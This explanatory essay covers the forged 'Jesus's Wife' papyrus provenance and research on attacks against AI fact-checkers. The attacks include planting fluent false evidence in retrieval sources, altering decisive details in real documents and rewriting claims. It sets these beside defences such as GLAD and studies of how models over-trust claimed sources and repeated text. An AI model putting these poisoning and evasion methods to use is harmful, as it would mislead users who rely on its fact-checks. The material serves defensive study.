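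A forensic examiner told Sabar that someone could have made the letter by laying new text across the middle of a real one and photocopying the result. The signature and letterhead would then be real, as they could have been in a forged Killian memo.

### King's change of mind and Fritz's denial

Sabar offered to tell King his findings before publication, but she was not interested. She told him she had not "engaged the provenance questions at all" and did not consider Fritz's papers good data. On June 16, 2016, the day after Sabar's article appeared online, she called to say that the article "tips the balance towards forgery", as The Atlantic's *The Scholar Who Discovered the 'Jesus's Wife' Fragment* reports. She told the Boston Globe that all of Fritz's provenance material appeared to be fabricated, according to Christian Today's *'Gospel of Jesus' wife' was probably forged, academic who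 discovered it concedes*.

King added that a definitive finding would require scientific proof or a confession, because the papyrus could in theory be authentic even if its history was false. PaleoJudaica (2016), a blog on ancient Judaism, agreed that this was conceivable but compared it to winning the lottery.

Her reasoning about the papers is sound, because smugglers of real antiquities also have a strong motive to forge papers. Egypt revised its law to claim every antiquity discovered after 1983, so a letter dated 1982 would be very useful to a smuggler. If forged papers accompany 30% of genuine papyri from unknown sources and 90% of forged ones, finding them raises the odds of forgery by only a factor of 3. The lines copied from Thompson were far stronger evidence, and King had known about them for two years. Sabar's findings mattered mainly because they discredited the only papers that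 dated the fragment to before 2002.

Fritz denied forging the fragment when Sabar asked him directly. He also guaranteed in writing that neither he nor anyone else had forged or altered it since he acquired it, which leaves open what happened earlier. Sabar showed that Fritz had the training to attempt such a forgery and had given false accounts of his part in the affair, but did not prove that he forged the fragment. According to Jacobs, Fritz had still not admitted to forging it in 2023.

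### Asserted and checked provenance

Forensic specialists told Sabar that anyone who could fake an ancient papyrus could easily fake its ownership papers. Jones wrote that provenance is "perhaps the hardest thing of all to forge". Both can be right, because a document is easy to fake, but the events it describes involve other people, who remember them and keep files. Whoever made the Munro letter chose every word in it but could not change the letters Munro had sent to others or the date when his institute changed its stationery.

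Provenance is asserted, not checked, when the only evidence for it is documents from the seller. Checking it requires people or archives independent of the seller to confirm what those documents say. Until then, the documents are more content to authenticate. Someone selling a forgery can supply a contract as easily as someone selling a real papyrus, so the contract alone has a Bayes factor close to 1.

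Suppose independent sources could confirm 70% of true ownership histories and would mistakenly confirm 2% of false ones. A confirmation would then multiply the odds that a history is true by 35. A failure to confirm would multiply them by about 0.3, lowering a 50% probability to 23%. That would count against some honest owners, since witnesses die and families throw papers away. But Sabar found sources that contradicted the papers, which is much worse for a seller than a lack of confirmation. When he asked Fritz for one living person who could support any part of his story, Fritz said he had none.

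The independent sources can also be wrong. Laukamp's relatives were recalling events from 16 years earlier, and they distrusted Fritz. The letterhead and typeface evidence did not depend on their memories, and none of the comparison letters came from Fritz. Digital files, unlike a papyrus, can carry cryptographic proof of origin, which lets a recipient do part of this check without tracking down witnesses.

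A verifier can check a seller's account only if it contains names and dates to look up. Fritz complained to Sabar that King should not have mentioned the Munro letter in her article, since critics could use it against the papyrus if it turned out to be "fishy". He conceded that her openness was perhaps "the most honest thing to do".

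## Experiments that plant coherent false evidence in a fact-checker's sources

Anyone who can add text to the collection a fact-checker searches can supply both a false claim and the evidence for it, as Konrad Kujau supplied both the Hitler diaries and some of the handwriting samples. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) measured the harm such planted evidence does. They also built a defense, GLAD, that evaluates each piece of evidence by how well it agrees with the rest.

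### Five false sentences for every claim

Their fact-checker has two parts, a retriever and a verifier. The retriever turns the claim and every sentence in the collection into vectors, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It returns the sentences with the highest cosine similarity to the claim, a measure that is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. The verifier then takes the claim and those sentences and outputs a verdict. The researchers tried two retrievers, with 137 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and used a small language model, DeBERTa-v3-base, as the verifier.

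The experiments tested the system on two benchmarks whose evidence comes from ordinary web reports. RAWFC has three verdicts (true, false and half true), 1,612 training claims and about 248,000 evidence sentences. LIAR-RAW has six verdicts, 10,065 training claims and about 627,000 sentences.

For every training claim, Google's Gemma 3 model wrote five sentences supporting a wrong verdict, each with a different approach. The sentences denied true claims, backed false ones and presented half-true ones as entirely true or entirely false. One true claim was that Amazon had asked the public for donations to pay contractors' sick leave. One sentence written to counter it cited a company denial, and another said the money had gone only to full-time staff.

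The planted sentences made up 3.1% of the RAWFC collection and 7.4% of LIAR-RAW, but a much larger share of the search results. Their share was highest, at 35.2%, when the larger retriever returned ten sentences for each LIAR-RAW claim. That is about three and a half planted sentences per claim, presumably mostly from the five written about that claim. When the same retriever returned only three sentences, the share was 17.4%, so the best real evidence usually still ranked above the planted text.

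### What fell by 46.9%

The researchers scored the verdicts with F1, which combines two measures. For the verdict "true", precision is the share of the system's "true" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of true claims that it labels "true". Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and a system with several verdicts usually gets the average over all of them.

In the case with 35.2% planted text, F1 fell from 0.2797 to 0.1484, a relative loss of 46.9%. Random guessing among six equally common verdicts would score about 0.17, so the verifier was weak before the attack and no better than guessing after it. On RAWFC the losses ranged from 1.1% to 15.2%.

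Qazi and colleagues attribute the larger losses on LIAR-RAW partly to its finer verdict scale, since planted evidence only has to move a verdict by one step to cause an error. The amount of real evidence probably matters too. RAWFC has about 154 real sentences per training claim and LIAR-RAW only 62, so the five planted sentences were a larger share of the evidence in LIAR-RAW.

For these figures, the researchers trained each configuration only once, from a single random seed. When they later repeated some of the tests with five seeds, average F1 again fell by about half on LIAR-RAW, but by only 7% on RAWFC, hardly more than the variation between seeds.

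A more important limit is that the researchers planted sentences only in the evidence for the training claims. They tested the verifier on clean evidence, so the experiment doesn't show that a trained verifier is misled by false passages it reads. During training, the verifier repeatedly saw true claims beside sentences that contradicted them and false claims beside sentences that supported them. It probably learned that evidence is a poor guide to the right answer, or even that it points the wrong way, and then applied this to the clean evidence. Anyone who trains a verifier on text collected from the web faces this risk, but it is different from the risk of a finished model reading a planted page.

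### False documents in front of larger models

In *GPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested finished models on planted documents. They gave GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 638 claims, each with three documents, and asked for one of six verdicts. They then replaced one, two or all three documents with false ones. The version that did the most damage on average used real documents in which the attacker had changed only the decisive names, dates or amounts.

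When asked for a direct verdict, GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time with clean documents, 39% with one altered document, 33% with two and 18% with three. DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 53% to 39%, 30% and then 9%. A single altered document lowered each model's accuracy by more than ten points, even though the real documents still outnumbered it.

More elaborate procedures did not reliably help. One of them, RAFTS, has the model write arguments for and against the claim before judging it. With it, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 52% to 9% after one document was altered. A score that gives partial credit for neighboring verdicts fell only from 82.5 to 61.4, so many of the errors were near misses. When a model always argues both sides, one false document probably leads it to a verdict like "half true".

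When all three documents were replaced, average accuracy was 9.2% for altered real documents and 11.6% to 14.6% for the other attacks, which used invented passages or hidden instructions. An altered document keeps the style, structure and apparent source of the original, so checking its content reveals little wrong. Comparing it with the publisher's copy would reveal the change at once.

### Why earlier defenses missed the planted text

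Many defenses assume that planted text will look odd. A perplexity filter, for example, discards the passages whose wording a language model rates as least likely. This works against the near-gibberish that some attacks produce to rank highly in a search, but not against fluent lies. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a perplexity filter had an AUROC of 0.25, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The filter usually scored the planted passages as less odd than the real ones.

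Other defenses look for tricks that lift a document in the search results. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) presents two of these and notes that they may fail if the search would have returned the false document without such tricks. For example, a page that places Mount Everest in Spain is as relevant to a question about Everest's location as a page with the right answer.

Qazi and colleagues tested two defenses that compare the retrieved passages with one another. TrustRAG, which sorts the passages into two clusters and discards the smaller one, removed between 54% and 72% of the planted sentences. RAGDefender caught only 27% to 38%, although Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) had reported in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* that it detected 94% of planted passages.

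Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to RAGDefender being designed for anomalous text, whereas their own sentences are fluent. This is doubtful because Kim and colleagues had also tested RAGDefender on fluent passages written by language models. RAGDefender looks for passages that are too similar to one another. In one of Kim and colleagues' collections, the average similarity was 0.976 among planted passages and only 0.309 among real ones. Planted passages also outnumbered real ones four to one in the test that gave the 94% figure. The five planted sentences in the newer study were a minority and made different points, so RAGDefender probably mistook the more uniform real evidence for the attack. In one RAWFC test, the system's F1 was 0.507 with RAGDefender and 0.519 with no defense.

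### Scoring each passage by its agreement with the others

GLAD makes the opposite assumption, that a planted sentence will agree less than a real one with the other evidence retrieved for the claim. The system retrieves 20 sentences, and GLAD keeps the 10 that look least suspicious. It uses two scores. The similarity score compares meanings:

agreement of a sentence = sum of its cosine similarities to the other 19 ÷ 19

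Lower agreement makes a sentence more suspicious. The word score sorts the 20 sentences into three clusters based only on the words they share, treats the largest cluster as genuine, and penalizes sentences that are far from its center or in a small cluster. GLAD rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. It does not account for who published a sentence, although language models favor some sources over others.

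The table gives the results for both retrievers, averaged over five seeds. Recovery is the share of the lost F1 that a filter restored, and it is negative if the filter lowered F1 further.

| Filter | Planted text removed, RAWFC | Planted text removed, LIAR-RAW | Recovery, RAWFC | Recovery, LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | 68–72% | 54–55% | 71–73% | 47–70% |
| RAGDefender | 27–29% | 35–38% | −34% to 0% | 3–8% |
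| Similarity score alone | 74–78% | 57–58% | 43–80% | 45–54% |
| Word score alone | 17–18% | 25–27% | −116% to −8% | 4–14% |
| GLAD | 85–86% | 70–72% | 72–139% | 73–80% |

On LIAR-RAW with the smaller retriever, GLAD raised F1 from 0.140 to 0.236, compared with 0.271 for a clean collection. The recovery figures for RAWFC are less informative because the attack did so little harm there that small random differences become large percentages. When there was no attack, GLAD changed F1 by at most 0.012.

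The detection rates look less impressive when compared with random discarding. GLAD discards half of the sentences it receives, and discarding half at random would remove about 50% of the planted ones. TrustRAG's 54% to 55% on LIAR-RAW is therefore barely better than chance. If all five planted sentences are among the 20 that GLAD receives, a 70% detection rate still leaves one or two among the ten that the verifier reads. None of the five filters tested discarded sentences at random, so there is no baseline to show how much of the recovery came from good detection.

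The word score is harmful when used alone. It removed only 17% to 27% of the planted sentences and discarded real evidence. With the larger retriever on RAWFC, it lowered F1 from 0.533 to 0.485. If it had discarded the other ten sentences, it would have removed 73% to 83% of the planted ones, about as many as GLAD did, though it might also have lost the most relevant real evidence. The planted sentences stay close to the claim and repeat its words, so their vocabulary is more typical of the topic than that of real reporting.

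Even so, adding the word score to the similarity score raised detection from 57–78% to 70–86%. Averaging the two scores can help if real sentences that look suspicious on one tend to look safe on the other, because some of the errors then cancel. The benefit may not last, because Gemma wrote the planted sentences without any information about GLAD. Qazi and colleagues acknowledge that a forger who knew how GLAD worked could match the vocabulary of the real evidence, and they call a test against such a forger the most pressing next step.

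### When planted passages become the majority

A passage's average agreement with the others rises with the size and uniformity of its group. If planted passages are as similar to one another as real passages are, and the two groups are less similar to each other, the planted passages have the higher average agreement as soon as they outnumber the real ones. GLAD's similarity score then starts to count against the real ones.

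If a fact-checker judges passages by their average agreement with the others, planted near-copies can look less suspicious than real passages even when they are in the minority. Kim and colleagues measured similarities of 0.976 among planted passages and 0.309 among real ones. If we assume a similarity of 0.3 between a planted and a real passage, and two of 20 passages are planted, each planted passage has an average agreement of 0.336 and each real one has 0.308. A filter for duplicates could catch the two copies, but it would have more trouble with passages that make the same false point in different words.

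Mohanty and colleagues tested a question-answering system in which one of the defenses scores each retrieved passage partly by how many words it shares with the others. They expected this consistency score to start favoring planted text when more than half of the passages were planted. The shift came at 21% on one collection, 25% on another and 56% on a third. The third consists of short web extracts full of stock phrases, so its real passages shared an unusually large number of words.

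The system also has three language models from different companies answer each question and vote. The table shows the results for 100 questions as the researchers replaced more of the five retrieved passages.

| Planted passages out of five | Questions answered as the attacker wanted | Average agreement among the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
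| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed slightly more when all the evidence was false than when all of it was real, so high agreement barely helps distinguish the two cases (its Bayes factor is close to 1). Using models from different companies did not make their errors independent, because all three read the same passages.

The defense gave more weight to where each passage came from than to agreement or relevance. But the experimenters had labeled the planted documents as poisoned, an advantage they concede a real system would not have. Even with these labels, when four of the five passages were planted, a planted passage had the highest trust score for 32% of the questions.

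An attacker can supply most of the evidence about a claim without flooding the web. If nobody has written about the claim yet, the first few planted pages may be all there is to find. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Du and colleagues in which accuracy fell as the amount of fabricated evidence grew. The most vulnerable claims were those that the real evidence could not settle either way, which are also the claims for which a fact-checker most needs its search.

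### Attacks that change only the claim

Planting evidence is one of several ways to deceive a fact-checker. In their survey, Liu and colleagues count 53 published attacks, of which 38 invent or reword claims, 13 tamper with evidence, and 2 construct misleading pairs of claim and evidence. Existing defenses addressed only 13 of the 53 attacks, including 2 of the 13 that tamper with evidence.

Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DECEIVE-AFC*, argue that attacks on claims are a more realistic threat than planted evidence, because anyone can reword a claim and submit it, but planting evidence requires some control over the sources. This argument is a good one when the sources are a curated collection, but anyone can publish on the open web. Qazi and colleagues cite research by Nicholas Carlini and others that found an attacker could insert content into widely used web datasets for less than $60.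 Getting a search engine to return that content for a particular claim may be harder.

DECEIVE-AFC rewrites a claim while trying to preserve its meaning. The rewrites are meant to misdirect a fact-checker's search, make its reasoning harder, or turn a simple claim into one that takes several steps to check. AI agents try each rewrite on a stand-in fact-checker and revise those that don't fool it. Ou and colleagues then tested the rewrites on three other fact-checking systems that search the web. Their test set had 1,642 claims, about half of them true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

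| Fact-checking system | Accuracy on original claims | Accuracy on rewritten claims |
|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% |

Cruder changes, such as misspellings and look-alike characters, left DEFAME's accuracy above 70%. Because a rewrite can change what a claim means, a wrong verdict is not always the system's fault. Ou and colleagues therefore checked the rewrites for changes in meaning, partly with human reviewers. When only the rewrites that passed were counted, the attack succeeded on 19% to 31% of claims, depending on the system.

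The stand-in fact-checker was right on 90.5% of the original claims, partly because its search often found published fact-checks of them. Its accuracy fell to 57.4% on the rewritten claims, probably in part because the new wording kept the search from finding those articles. Because this attack leaves the evidence untouched, a filter like GLAD would have no planted passages to remove. Ou and colleagues suggest training verifiers on pairs of original and rewritten claims, and checking how a system has interpreted a claim and what it has searched for before relying on the results.

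## How language models weigh a claim's fit against its source

A planted passage misleads an AI fact-checker only if the model accepts its claim. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) found in *ClashEval* that GPT-4o, then a leading model, gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in a retrieved document 61% of the time. They also found that models did this less often the further the wrong answer was from the truth. Experiments from 2026 measure how much a model's acceptance of a claim depends on what it would have answered on its own, and how much on the claim's supposed source.

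In the largest of these studies, Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on twelve open-weight models with roughly 3 to 70 billion parameters. The problems came from eight domains, including arithmetic, logic puzzles, genetics and quantum mechanics.

### Recording the model's own answer first

In one example, a calculator shows 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. The right answer has to end in 7, and 137 does, so checking the last digit doesn't expose the error. If the calculator had shown 138, the error would have been almost the same size, but anyone could have caught it from the last digit alone.

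Kawada and Kellis wanted to know whether a model accepts 137 because a calculator reported it or because the model was already likely to answer 137. So they first gave each model the problem without the calculator's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every continuation of a text, so they could read the probability of "137" even when the model would have written "127". They also sampled 48 answers per problem to see how often the model was right and which wrong answer it gave most often.

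Two other kinds of trial used the same problems. In one, the model only judged whether a given answer was correct. In the other, a tool or a user supplied an answer and the model then solved the problem itself.

The main comparison was between a model's own most common wrong answer and other wrong answers that were about as far from the truth and did equally well on the last-digit test. All nine models that took the arithmetic tests accepted their own usual error more often than these matched errors. Gemma-4-31B accepted its usual error in 65% of trials and the matched errors in 6%. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted their usual error in 99% of trials and the matched errors in 63% to 66%.

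These acceptance rates overstate the harm. On 77% to 96% of the problems, depending on the model, the usual error was already more probable than the right answer before anyone suggested it, so the model would often have made the same mistake without the source. The harm is clearer on problems that a model could solve alone, where suggesting a wrong answer close to the truth reduced the share of right answers from 76% to 22% in one comparison and from 100% to 41% in another. On problems that were almost impossible for the model, the same kind of suggestion raised the share from 0.4% to 16%, presumably because it gave the model roughly the right number.

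### Why a low prior weight does not protect against plausible errors

Kawada and Kellis describe the effect of a reported answer with a formula close to Bayes' rule. If a source reports answer A, and B is any other answer, then

odds of A over B after the report = (odds of A over B before the report)^w × push

The push is the factor by which the report favors A. The exponent w, called the prior weight, measures how strongly the model's initial preference among answers affects its final answer. For a Bayesian reasoner, the prior weight is one and the push is the Bayes factor. On arithmetic, the nine models had prior weights between 0.20 and 0.65, so all of them gave their initial preferences too little weight.

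Relying less on its expectations doesn't make such a model less vulnerable to plausible errors, as a made-up example shows. Before any report, a model assigns 137 twice the probability of the true answer, 127, and assigns 138 only one fiftieth the probability of 127. A report of either wrong answer has a push of 3.

| Wrong answer reported | Odds over 127 before the report | Odds after, with a prior weight of 1 | Odds after, with a prior weight of 0.4 |
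|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 2 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 138 | 1 to 50 | 1 to 17 | 1 to 1.6 |

With a prior weight of 0.4, the model still accepts 137 and rejects 138, but it rejects 138 by a much smaller margin than a Bayesian would. The plausible error's advantage over the implausible one shrinks from a factor of 100 to about 6, and would disappear only at a weight of zero. A low prior weight therefore makes a model easier to mislead with implausible errors, but plausible errors are still the most persuasive.

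It also reduces the influence of the model's prior. If a model assigns the truth 1,000 times the probability of some falsehood, a prior weight of 0.4 reduces that ratio to about 16, so a source has to favor the falsehood by a factor of only about 16 to make the two equally likely.

The pushes that Kawada and Kellis measured were far larger than 3, multiplying the odds of the reported answer by at least about 1,000. That could be reasonable if the source is a good calculator with scattered errors, as with Laplace's numbered tickets, but not if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model or is a forger who imitates them. Leaving aside models that accepted nearly everything, the odds that a model accepted its usual error were also 1.9 to 4.4 times higher than for other wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for the error's initial probability. This is the wrong direction, because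 a reader who suspects a forger should be more careful with the falsehood a forger would choose.

### What a claimed source adds

All nine models accepted wrong answers more readily from a tool than from a user. The tool's name made little difference. When a user gave the wrong number, "My calculator showed" was more persuasive than "I believe the answer is" by a median of about 18 percentage points, even though the model had only the user's word in both cases.

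Kawada and Kellis call the source stated for a claim its "claimed provenance." It is only an assertion, so a forged result labeled "calculator output" gets the same extra credence as a real calculator's output.

In six of the eight models measured, attributing a wrong answer to a tool rather than a user raised acceptance less when the model already found the answer likely. The difference was about 4 to 17 percentage points, and no model clearly showed the opposite. Part of the reason may be that models accept likely answers so often that a better source can raise acceptance only a little. A forger therefore has less need to fake a trusted source when a claim fits the model's expectations, while acceptance of a surprising truth depends more on who appears to be reporting it.

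Newer models also respond to such wording. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short everyday scenario and a sentence of new information that made some conclusion more or less likely. The sentence began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 model set-ups, including ones with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the "Someone said that" version moved the model's stated probability 2 to 9 percentage points less in the expected direction. A forger can avoid this reduction by leaving out "someone said", and nobody has established how large the reduction should be for these scenarios.

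Models also prefer some kinds of sources to others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or product. The researchers attributed the tables to invented sources, such as a town's civil registry, a local newspaper or a social media account, so the models had no prior knowledge of the facts or the sources. The models tended to favor government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either individuals or social media accounts.

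Repetition reversed this order. When the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, without adding a source, all the models preferred it to the government's, and the average preference shifted by 30 percentage points. The shift was 34 points when two different users each had a table, but only 6 when both users were listed above a single table. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it, so a forger can gain nearly as much by posting a claim twice as by having a second person post it.

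In Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests, by contrast, models largely ignored an exact repeat of a tool's message. Those models had prior expectations about the right answer, while Schuster and colleagues' models had no information about the invented entities beforehand and had to choose between two tables. Either difference might explain the conflict, but neither study tests this. Schuster and colleagues also trained one small model to give the same answer with and without the repeat and told it to consider credibility, which together reduced the repetition effect by up to 79%. Asking models to ignore repetition also reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order of preference.

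### Reliable outlets and popular ones

A fact-checker that searches the web has to account for differences in reliability among real news outlets. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models in nearly 670,000 trials with 132 outlets, chosen to separate reliability from popularity. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told it that a particular outlet had given an answer, either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three, and asked again.

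How far a model changed its answer was only weakly related to the outlet's reliability, with a rank correlation of 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with the outlet's popularity was also weak, at 0.07. These correlations are hard to interpret because the questions involve numbers of very different sizes, so the size of a change may depend mostly on the question. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing responses to the same question with the same size of error. By this measure, a model made the larger change for the more reliable outlet 51% to 52% of the time, barely more than chance.

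Ashkinaze and colleagues found similar results with two models when they added that a web search had confirmed what the outlet said. They were testing whether the models' responses could be defended as reasonable doubt about the attribution, since a reliable newspaper is unlikely to have published a wildly wrong figure.

The models had some information about the outlets' reliability. When the researchers asked them to rate an outlet's reliability before answering again, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with a composite of published ratings. How much they changed their answers then had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but still only 0.09 with the published ones. Asking for a rating takes little effort and helps a little, but it can't make up for a model's mistakes about which outlets are reliable.

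A source's credibility can also depend on how well it suits the claim. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, used language models to repeat an experiment in which people rated meaningless New Age statements as more credible from a physicist than from a spiritual leader. The models rated the spiritual leader's statements as more credible in ten of twelve set-ups. When Guan rewrote the statements in equally meaningless physics vocabulary, the physicist came out ahead in ten of the twelve. It makes some sense to trust a physicist about physics, but the models were responding to a match between speaker and vocabulary, both of which a forger can choose.

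Guan also gave models a record of river forecasts in which one villager had been right 18 times out of 20 and another only 10 times. All six models trusted the better forecaster more on new forecasts, and five also trusted that villager more when the villager gave natural explanations for other events, such as a summer fever. They trusted the villager's explanations involving spirits hardly any more. So a good record made a claim only slightly more credible when the models found that kind of claim implausible.

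### Checking an answer and using the check

A fact-checker could compensate for its expectations by testing each claim before accepting it. Kawada and Kellis examined this with logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Each puzzle lists conditions on a set of true-or-false variables. A solution has to satisfy every condition, so anyone can check a proposed solution by going down the list.

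When asked to solve a puzzle after seeing an invalid solution, the twelve models returned that solution in 93% to 100% of trials. When asked only to judge the same solutions, and allowed to work through them first, eleven of the models rejected at least 90% and the twelfth rejected 73%. Each model still returned 93% to 100% of the solutions it had rejected when it was asked to solve the puzzles. Qwen3-32B rejected all 2,287 invalid solutions as a judge and returned all of them as a solver.

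Qwen judged and solved in separate trials, so it adopted solutions that it would have rejected if asked, rather than rejecting a solution and then adopting it in the same conversation. The models that had room to work saw only invalid solutions, so a model that called everything invalid would have had a 100% rejection rate. A separate test on individual conditions gives better evidence of checking ability. In that test, eleven models averaged 67% to 100% accuracy across valid and invalid cases. Rejecting a solution also doesn't supply a better one, and the smallest model could solve only 2.6% of the puzzles unaided.

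The gap was smaller but still large in physics and molecular biology. In the comparisons where a model's checking was informative, the model adopted 42% to 99% of the wrong answers it had rejected elsewhere. The models rarely did much checking on their own. Ten of the twelve typically used at most 33 of the 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) allowed for working. Gemma-4-31B was the exception, and its rate of adopting wrong answers fell from 45% to 21% as its working got longer. This suggests that the problem is partly that models don't check answers unless asked.

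All nine models accepted errors in the sum that passed the last-digit test, like 137, more readily than errors that failed it, like 138, but mostly because they had already assigned the passing errors higher probabilities. Among errors with similar initial probabilities, the last digit still affected acceptance by the Gemma models but had little effect on the Llama models. Kawada and Kellis could detect in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B whether an answer passed the test, but changing that signal did not change the model's answer. In a Gemma model, changing the corresponding signal raised acceptance from 37% to 53%.

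### Impossible statistics in a conversation

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) looked for the same gap in material closer to a reporter's or analyst's work. The models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, and then had to estimate it. One source described a sensible method and, in some versions, added a statistic that could not be right. In a customer-retention task, for example, the source reported a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from a sample of 2,400. An interval from that sample should be about 3.5 percentage points wide, not 0.06.

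When given only this claim and asked to review its statistics, all six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, identified the specific flaw at least 95% of the time. In the chat, they often let it pass. Pradhan and Goley measured how far each estimate moved from the average of the other sources (0) toward the source with the statistic (1). When the other three sources all disagreed with that source, Opus scored 0.67 with the impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones, averaged over three tasks. Across all models, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

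Some models flagged the problem but still relied on the source. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, wrote that a tight interval was "suspicious" and that "Something seems off", then gave the source's analysis significant weight.

The 74% figure is an average over tasks that differ a lot. In the marketing task, the models identified the flaw at most 23% of the time even when reviewing the claim alone, so they mostly lacked the relevant knowledge rather than ignoring it. In the retention task, Opus seems to have used its knowledge. Averaged over all patterns of agreement among the sources, valid statistics raised the source's share of the total influence on Opus's estimates from 60% to 72%, while impossible ones left it at 60%. The public health task is the best evidence for a gap. Opus recognized an implausibly high correlation 96% of the time when it reviewed the claim alone, yet in the chat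 that correlation raised the source's share from 74% to 84%.

The researchers also tried a checklist that named the exact statistical tests to perform. It widened the gap between the scores for impossible and valid statistics in all six models. With the checklist, GPT-5.4's score was 0.26 for impossible statistics and 0.54 for valid ones, compared with 0.48 and 0.58 without it. These results are more encouraging than the researchers' conclusion that the checklist produced only general suspicion, which they drew because the models that became warier of impossible statistics also became warier of valid ones. But whoever wrote the checklist had to know the flaw in advance, and a forger can choose a flaw that is not on it or use statistics that are consistent but false.

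### From arithmetic to fact-checking

The prior weights from arithmetic can't be applied directly to news. A sum has one right answer, which a researcher can compute, and the source in Kawada and Kellis's experiments states a number. A fact-checker usually has to read several paragraphs and work out what they imply about a claim. The weights also vary by task within one model, since Llama-3.3-70B had a prior weight of 0.64 on arithmetic and 0.17 on the logic puzzles.

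In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) used a similar design on real fact-checks from PolitiFact, Snopes and a third collection. They asked seven models for a verdict on each claim several times without evidence, and counted a model as confident if its verdict was the same every time. If the verdict was right, they then showed the model false evidence, which GPT-4o had made by altering the real evidence. If the verdict was wrong, they showed it the real evidence. The table gives the results for five of the models.

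| Model | Right before seeing evidence | Confident right verdicts kept despite false evidence | Confident wrong verdicts corrected by real evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 64% | 72% | 41% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 60% | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 51% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 40% | 25% |
| Llama3-8B | 61% | 30% | 31% |

Initial expectations also matter. DeepSeek kept 72% of its right verdicts when it was confident and 44% when its earlier answers had varied. Real evidence corrected 67% of its wrong verdicts in the uncertain cases, compared with 41% in the confident ones. Five of the seven models kept right verdicts more often when they were confident, though in one of them the difference was tiny. Qwen and Llama kept them more often when they were uncertain.

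The table shows both kinds of error a verifier can make. False evidence overturned many correct verdicts, and real evidence failed to correct more than half of the confident wrong ones. The second result is surprising given the low prior weights in arithmetic, where models gave up their own answers easily. The results probably differ because a model can copy a reported number straight into its answer but has to interpret a passage of evidence, and its expectations can affect that interpretation.

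Of the arithmetic and logic results, the near-total adoption of rejected solutions is the least likely to carry over unchanged to fact-checking. Someone who rejects a puzzle solution has to find another, but a fact-checker can always answer "not enough information". But models don't use this option as often as they should. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, had models give a verdict and cite the sentences that supported it. The researchers then deleted those sentences, asked again, and repeated the process. Models often kept their verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence or none at all, whereas a model that relied on its evidence would soon have said that it didn't have enough.

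In one example, a model correctly judged the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London even after the supporting sentence was removed, because its training data covered Queen. But a model has no such information about an unfamiliar event, so it may judge a fabricated claim about one by its general expectations instead.

Deletion is an imperfect test because a document may contain other supporting sentences that the model didn't cite the first time. Deng and colleagues trained models on each claim once with its evidence and once without, teaching them to answer "not enough information" in the second case. To catch any remaining evidence, they used three other language models to find supporting sentences that human annotators had missed. On four fact-checking datasets, the trained models' verdicts depended more on the evidence than those of models with ordinary training.

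Many of the models in these studies are small or old, and newer ones may do better in some respects. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92% of the time when given a false claim, compared with 53% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Larger and newer models were also better at moving toward the truth, but no better at favoring reliable outlets. The models used outside information best on subjects where their existing knowledge was strongest, so a web search may help an AI fact-checker least on subjects where its knowledge is weak.

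## Chatbots asked about circulating fakes and surprising true events

Chatbots that answer the public have to find their own evidence, sometimes about an event from that morning, whereas researchers in the controlled studies chose the evidence and knew the right answers in advance. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fakes and false claims circulating online and found 39 major errors in five months. The errors came from ChatGPT, Grok (the chatbot built into X) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

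Many of the errors involved pictures and videos. Grok accepted as real AI-generated videos of a cost-of-living protest, a small boat crossing the English Channel, and Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, responding to criticism. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash both accepted AI videos of large crowds of Muslims praying in London's streets. Other items were real footage with a false caption, such as a fire in Glasgow that Grok and ChatGPT said was in Tel Aviv. Even a perfect detector of AI-generated video would not have caught that one, because the footage is authentic.

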